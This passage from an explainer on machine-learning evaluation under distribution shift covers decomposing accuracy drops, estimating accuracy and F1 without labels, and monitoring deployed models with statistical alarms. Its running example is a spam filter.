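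Cai and colleagues tried this on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They knew what caused each drop in accuracy because they had created the differences or chosen which information to leave out. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost, with standard errors of up to one point.

| Training data and target | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Rare or unseen cases |
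|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland, without data on education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, then everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, then everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

Each result suggested a remedy. Adding education to the first model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Training the second on people of all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. The third needed only a reweighting of its existing training data, which raised its accuracy from 69% to 80%.

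The third example also shows that the parts are only a loose guide to choosing a remedy. Its largest part covers rare or unseen cases, which would normally call for new data, but the old data already contained enough older people. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary and depends on how the shared population is defined, though they found that other reasonable definitions led to similar conclusions.

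A large second part can come from a missing feature or from a real change in the relation between the features and the outcome, and the calculation doesn't distinguish the two. In the first example, education may affect employment in the same way in both states. But people in Maryland have more education, and because the model didn't include it, the relation between the remaining features and employment appeared to change.

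The explanation for a drop also depends on the features used to compare the populations. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use in satellite photographs, using each network's internal features. For the network trained in the usual way, nearly all of the 7.4-point drop came from changed inputs. The second network, trained to represent photographs from the two populations similarly, dropped 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those counted as a changed relation between inputs and labels. An evaluator who saw only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the photographs.

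The method works only for measures that average a loss over cases, so it applies to accuracy but not directly to F1. An evaluator can still apply it to recall by using only the positive cases, and to the false positive rate by using only the negative ones. The method also fails if the two populations have no inputs in common.

Neither method shows whether the labels differ because the cases differ or because the labellers followed different rules. The firm can check by having the people who labelled the office's mail relabel a few hundred messages from the old test set, without showing them the old labels. If they often disagree with those labels, at least part of the gap comes from the labelling, and the firm should settle on one definition of spam before retraining the filter.

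## Estimating and monitoring performance when labels are missing

A labelled sample from the target is the best evidence of how a model performs there, but a firm may have to wait weeks for the labels or never get them. It usually has plenty of unlabelled mail from the new office and an old labelled test set. Three families of methods use these two sources to estimate accuracy, and some also estimate F1. Because the new labels are missing, each method relies on an assumption about how the new mail differs from the old.

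### Importance weighting

Importance weighting recalculates the score on the old test set after giving more weight to cases that are more common in the target. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of an input x in the test set and in the target, and let cᵢ be 1 if the model classifies test case i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

estimated accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a test set has 800 short messages and 200 long ones, while 60% of the new office's mail is long.

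| | Short messages | Long messages |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages | 800 | 200 |
| True positives | 60 | 20 |
| False positives | 20 | 30 |
| False negatives | 20 | 30 |
| Share of the target | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |

Accuracy on the test set is 0.90. The weighted number of errors is 40 × 0.5 + 60 × 3 = 200 out of 1,000, so the estimated accuracy for the new office is 0.80. Weighting the true positives, false positives and false negatives in the same way lowers F1 from 0.62 to 0.47.

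Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. The effective number of labels is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 500 here, so the firm's 1,000 weighted labels give about the same precision as 500 equally weighted ones.

With more than a few features, there are no simple groups to count. The evaluator can instead train a classifier, as described earlier, to tell sample cases from target cases, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a case a probability g of coming from the target, that case's weight is g / (1 − g).

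The method assumes covariate shift, and it needs labelled examples of every kind of case in the target. When the shift is roughly a covariate shift, the method can work very well. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* on a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They made inactive users more common in the new data. The weighted F1 score was off by 0.01 on average, compared with an error of 0.12 from assuming that F1 hadn't changed.

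The filter trained only on short messages breaks the second condition. Its sample contains messages with lengths from 0 to 1, while lengths in the target range from 0 to 2. Every sampled message gets the same weight, 0.5, so the estimated accuracy stays at 1.00 when the true value is 0.75. However, the problem is detectable from the average weight, which should be about 1 if the sample covers the whole target. An average of 0.5 means that half of the target has no counterpart in the sample.

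### Confidence methods

Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the highest is the model's confidence in its answer. If the probabilities were calibrated for the target population, average confidence there would equal accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, so their average confidence usually overestimates accuracy.

Garg and others proposed a simple correction in 2022, called average thresholded confidence.

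1. Compute the model's confidence on every case in a labelled validation set from the old population.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on that set.
3. Compute the model's confidence on every unlabelled target case.
4. Take the share of target cases above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

For example, if the model's accuracy on the validation set is 90% and its confidence is above 0.72 for 90% of that set, the threshold is 0.72. If its confidence is above 0.72 for 81% of the target cases, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

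Some cases above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right. These mistakes cancel out on the validation set because of how the threshold was set. In the target,

estimate − true accuracy = (share above the threshold but wrong) − (share below it but right).

The method therefore assumes that the share of cases above the threshold but wrong stays equal to the share below it but right. If these shares are 10% and 4% among the target cases, the true accuracy is 0.75 and the estimate of 0.81 is six points too high.

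In the message-length example, a logistic model's average confidence can rise from 0.86 on the sample to 0.93 on the target while its accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.75. Suppose the model gives a message of length x a spam probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))). This probability keeps rising with length, so the model is most confident about messages of length near 2, which are legitimate. Average thresholded confidence estimates the target accuracy as 1.00, because the model classified every sampled message correctly and its confidence on every longer message is above the threshold.

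A single threshold also works poorly when classes are unbalanced. Models trained on such data are often overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. If the rare class becomes common, a threshold that suited the old mix no longer does. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold, or other correction, for each predicted class. Its tool, MOVAL, averages several estimates made this way.

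They also estimate F1, which requires a probability for every case. If p is the calibrated probability that a case is positive, the expected number of true positives is the sum of p over the flagged cases, and the expected number of positives is the sum over all cases. So

estimated F1 = 2 × (sum of p over flagged cases) / (number flagged + sum of p over all cases).

Suppose a spam filter flags 100 of 1,000 messages. The average estimated probability of spam, p, is 0.80 for the flagged messages and 0.02 for the other 900. The estimated F1 is 160 / (100 + 80 + 18) = 0.81, and the estimated accuracy is 0.96. If 5% of the unflagged messages are spam, the true F1 is 0.71 and the true accuracy is 0.94. This small error in p makes the F1 estimate about ten points too high but the accuracy estimate less than three points too high, which helps explain why estimates of F1 are usually worse.

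### Agreement between models

The third family of methods compares the answers of several models. In the simplest version, the evaluator trains two copies of a model with different random seeds and estimates accuracy as the share of target cases on which they agree.

For two classes and two equally accurate copies, the agreement rate equals the accuracy only if the copies share exactly half of their errors. If both are 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases. If they make identical errors, they agree on all cases. Two copies of the threshold rule from the message-length example would make the same mistakes on long messages, so the estimated accuracy would again be 1.00.

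A more elaborate version relies on a pattern called accuracy on the line. Across many models, accuracy on the target often rises linearly with accuracy on the original test set, as it did for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. An evaluator who knew the line could predict a new model's target accuracy from its original accuracy, but fitting the line directly requires target labels.

*Data Curation Matters*, by Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), describes agreement on the line, a pattern in which the agreement between pairs of models on the target, like accuracy, is a linear function of its value on the original test set. When the two lines coincide, the evaluator can fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate target accuracy. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 80% of the original test set agree on 60% of the target, and pairs that agree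 on 90% of the original agree on 76% of the target. The line is then target score = 1.6 × (original score) − 0.68, so a model with an original accuracy of 0.85 should have a target accuracy of about 0.68.

A line fitted to models' target accuracy against their original accuracy can mislead even when it fits well. Mattioli and colleagues trained models to predict whether people in one US state earn more than $50,000 a year and tested them in other states, using text embeddings of the data (lists of numbers computed by a language model). Many of the models predicted the same class for everyone. The accuracy of such a model equals that class's share of the test set, so all of these models fall on one point in the plot. A dense cluster at one point can produce a strong correlation that doesn't reflect how well the working models perform in a new state. Evaluators should therefore plot the models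 and remove any that always predict the same class before fitting a line.

### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose an evaluator has labelled messages with lengths from 0 to 1 and unlabelled messages with lengths from 0 to 2. These data are consistent with at least three different possibilities for the messages longer than 1.

| Messages longer than 1 | Accuracy of the rule "spam if longer than 0.5" |
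|---|---|
| All are spam | 1.00 |
| Spam up to 1.5, legitimate above | 0.75 |
| All are legitimate | 0.50 |

The labelled messages are the same in all three cases, and so are the lengths of the unlabelled ones. Any method that uses only these data must give the same estimate in each case, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. More unlabelled messages don't help. If concept shift is possible too, even the labels of short messages may have changed, and the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1.

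Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues make the same point about their own tool, MOVAL, writing that performance on unlabelled data is "not identifiable in general without assumptions". They say some assumptions could limit the error, such as a bound on how far the distribution of confidence scores can move. They advise users to check that the labels mean the same thing in both populations and that the cases come from similar people and places. MOVAL is meant mainly for changes in data acquisition, such as a new make of scanner.

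### How large the errors are

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), compares nine existing methods on 18 image test sets and adds a new one, FRAP. FRAP uses a second model, such as CLIP, trained on a very large collection of captioned images. It rescales the second model's probabilities to match the confidence of the model under evaluation, then mixes the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It then measures how closely the evaluated model's predictions match the mixture and sets a threshold as in average thresholded confidence.

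The table shows the average error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points, and its range across the 18 test sets.

| Method | Average error | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two copies | 14.9 | 6.0 | 31.3 |
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 3.7 | 23.6 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| COTT, which compares predicted and known class mixes | 6.7 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
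| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

FRAP and COTT were each best on six test sets. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a source of random predictions, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, so CLIP accounts for a fairly small part of FRAP's accuracy. The range of errors matters more in practice, because an evaluator with a new, unlabelled dataset doesn't know whether an estimate is two points off or twelve.

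The ranking of methods also depends on the data. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) found that average thresholded confidence was wrong by 1.3 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and importance weighting by 5.7. On Amazon reviews from a different subgroup, the errors were 5.9 and 2.1 points, respectively.

The errors are larger for F1. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested 197 shifts in three image classification tasks, all of which have some very rare classes. The shifts included photographs of skin lesions from seven other collections.

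| Score to estimate | Error of the best earlier method | Error of MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 points | 3.1 points |
| F1 | 20.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Recall | 19.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Precision | 27.3 points | 24.1 points |

An F1 estimate that is typically wrong by 15 points is of little use for deciding whether a model is good enough. MOVAL's F1 estimates were more accurate for models that outline organs and lesions in medical scans, with errors of 3.4 points for 2D images and 7.7 for 3D images. The researchers chose a different combination of estimates for each task and measure, so a new user may get somewhat larger errors.

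Some evaluators only need to know which of several models will do best on the target. *ODP-Bench*, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), tests ten methods on this task, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, it reports the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. The last column counts the methods with a correlation above 0.7.

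| Target data | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement on the line | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 of 10 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
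| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

Earlier researchers had mostly tested their methods on artificial corruptions, on which nearly all methods work. The methods did worst on subgroups for which a shortcut fails. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, blond hair is correlated with being female, and models confidently label blond men as not blond. Confidence is then high where accuracy is low, and models that use the same shortcut agree with each other even when they are wrong. To check whether shortcuts were the problem, Yu and colleagues tested some of the methods on single classes from another collection, which are also subgroups but don't involve a strong shortcut, and most of these methods ranked the models well.

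A high rank correlation doesn't mean the estimated accuracy is right. The original ImageNet scores also ranked models well but were too high for the rebuilt test set.

An evaluator can measure the likely error of an estimation method by testing it on shifts where the true performance is known. The firm could hide the labels of one office at a time, estimate the filter's F1 there and compare the estimate with the true value. If the estimates for five offices are wrong by 2 to 11 points, an estimate for a sixth needs a margin of at least 11 points. Even that margin may be too small if the sixth office differs from the others in a new way.

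### Scores over time

Once a model is in use, the evaluator has to notice when its performance changes. If labels keep arriving, the simplest monitor is a chart of accuracy or F1, but a cumulative score reacts slowly, like the running score for the short-message filter. Suppose a filter's error rate is 5% for n weeks and then rises to 15%. The cumulative error rate takes another n weeks to reach 10%, which is a full year if the rise comes after a year of use. The error rate over the latest four weeks passes 10% in the third week after the rise.

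A shorter window shows changes sooner but contains fewer labels. With 200 labelled messages a week, an error rate of 5% has a margin of error of 1.5 points over four weeks and 3 points over one. If 10% of the messages are spam, four weeks contain 80 spam messages, and a recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about nine points. Plotting a short and a long window together helps distinguish a sudden failure from a slow decline.

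Labels often arrive late. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and a loan can take months to default. In Leest and colleagues' cancellation example, the outcome is known 37 days after the prediction, so the latest complete score covers predictions made more than a month ago.

The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative. Six months after a bank issues a group of loans, it knows the outcome only for borrowers who repaid or defaulted early, and a score on those loans may be far from the score for the whole group. An evaluator should therefore group cases by prediction date and wait to score each group until nearly all its labels have arrived. In the meantime, the evaluator can estimate the score without labels, then compare each estimate with the true score once it is available to judge how far to trust the next estimate.

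### Alarms from inputs and model scores

A monitor can work without labels by comparing recent data with data from a reference period. It can compare the inputs, using the sample-against-target classifier described earlier or a test on each feature, or it can compare the model's output scores. A common choice for scores is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 55% of the latest 100 are, the statistic is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic passes a set threshold.

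*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to AI systems. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

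A run counted as a detection if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change raised no alarm. By this measure, the monitor succeeded in 86.8% of 800 runs. Every run eventually raised an alarm, so the remaining 13.2% were false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 24 to 94 prompts across combinations of classifier and change.

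This test was fairly easy because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In simulations that mixed a small share of changed prompts into the traffic, the monitor caught at least 80% of cases only once that share reached 20%. A cumulative sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts.

False alarms were a bigger problem on varied traffic. Leong set the threshold for one classifier on uniform harmless prompts, then ran the monitor on a mixture of other harmless prompts that included general conversation, computer code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The reference data for a monitor therefore have to represent ordinary use, just as a test set does.

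The precision of a monitor's alarms, meaning the share that are real, depends on how often performance drops. Suppose it drops in two weeks of a year, and the monitor catches 90% of such weeks. With a weekly false alarm rate of 4.3%, the firm would expect 1.8 true alarms and about 2.2 false ones that year. At 23.4%, it would expect 11.7 false ones, and only about one alarm in eight would be real.

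### Tests that limit false alarms over a whole run

Repeating an ordinary test eventually makes a false alarm almost certain. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Leong's threshold accounts for repeated testing, but only over streams about as long as the ones used to set it. Sequential tests limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

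One kind of monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, with each new score, bets that the average has moved away from its reference value. If the average hasn't moved, the bets are fair and the money isn't expected to grow. The money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so setting the alarm there limits false alarms to 5%. This guarantee requires the exact reference average. In Leong's simulations, estimating it from 500 scores raised the false alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%. In one comparison, the betting test detected all 120 changes but took 36 prompts on average, compared with 28 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor with the same reference data.

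A test for changed scores still doesn't test for lost accuracy. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), describes one that does, which other researchers had developed for labelled data. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the error rate so far > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance.

The lower bound is built to hold at every point in time at once. If the original error rate is at most 6% and the firm tolerates a rise of five percentage points, the alarm sounds once the firm is confident that the average error rate since the start exceeds 11%. The method works for any shift if the cases are independent. But it tracks a cumulative average, so it reacts slowly when errors rise after a long period of good performance. Starting a new test every quarter would help, though each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

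Schirmer and colleagues adapted the test to unlabelled data, using low confidence as a sign of error. Apart from allowances for sampling error, their bound for the error rate is

error rate so far ≥ (share of new cases with low confidence) − (share of old cases with low confidence that the model got right).

Suppose a model was right but had low confidence on 5% of the old cases, and it has low confidence on 25% of the new cases. Its error rate on the new cases is at least 20% if it is right with low confidence on no more than 5% of them, or if confident errors make up for any excess over 5%.

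The method was tested on models that keep adjusting themselves to incoming data. It raised no alarm on unchanged ImageNet images, but raised one within 25 steps when the images had heavy noise. It also raised no alarm on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. For an ordinary model that doesn't adjust itself, the assumption behind the guarantee failed throughout on the noisiest images, so the guarantee is less secure for most deployed classifiers, and checking the assumption requires labels.

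A monitor that limits false alarms can still miss real failures. In the message-length example, a smaller share of the logistic model's predictions are uncertain on the target than on its own sample, so this monitor would never raise an alarm, even though the error rate has risen from 0 to 25%.

### Why an alarm doesn't show harm

Monitoring model scores has the same limits as the input comparisons described earlier. It can raise an alarm over a harmless change, and it misses a change in which labels are correct, such as when the marketing team decides that it wants trade newsletters.

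An alarm may not even mean that the population has changed. Leest and colleagues give an example from the streaming service, where the model uses each customer's recent listening time. If people listen less, their recorded listening time falls and more of them cancel. Recorded time also falls if a software fault stops the system from matching customers with their listening records, because the system fills the gaps with zeros. In that case, people are no more likely to cancel than before.

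A real change in customer behaviour and a fault that loses records need different estimation methods. Importance weighting was very accurate for the real change. When the researchers simulated the fault instead, its F1 estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change, because it treated active customers with missing records as inactive. Optimal transport, which matches new cases to old labelled ones and assumes that the outcomes haven't changed, was off by only 0.05 for the fault but by 0.41 for the real change.

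Leest and colleagues handle data faults and population change together by reproducing the fault in old labelled data and weighting only by features that the fault didn't affect. When values were missing and the population changed, the average error in the cancellation model's estimated F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The researchers simulated the faults, so they knew what they were. A firm would first have to find its own faults by recording details such as failed matches, missing values and the age of its data.

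The size of a data fault is a poor predictor of how much it harms model performance. In one simulated week, customer profiles were missing for a large share of users, but restoring them would hardly have improved F1. Correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped far more. In another week, the model's performance dropped sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled, and the method did not detect the drop.

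### When an alarm should lead to new labels

After an alarm, the firm should look for a fault first, because repairing one is usually cheaper than labelling and labels collected in the meantime would describe a broken system. If it finds none, it should see which messages have become more common and compare them with the old test set. New labels are worth the cost if any of these is true:

- the new messages include a kind that the test set lacks
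- the filter did badly on those messages in the old test
- an estimate without labels, after subtracting its usual error, falls below the lowest score the firm accepts
- users have started to complain about errors, or the few labels that have arrived look worse than usual.

If none applies, the firm can reset the monitor's reference data. Otherwise it should draw a random sample from all the mail since the change, not only from the messages that look new. With about 300 labels, it can estimate an accuracy near 0.90 to within three or four percentage points. Estimating F1 takes more labels if spam is rare, in which case the designs that label flagged and unflagged messages at different rates reduce the labeling somewhat.

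The firm also needs to label some messages even when there is no alarm, because concept shift and confident errors may not trigger one. Labelling 50 random messages a week gives 650 in a quarter, enough to measure an accuracy of 0.90 to within about 2.3 percentage points. If the firm had done this with the filter trained only on short messages, the first week's 50 would probably have included about a dozen long legitimate messages that the filter had wrongly flagged.
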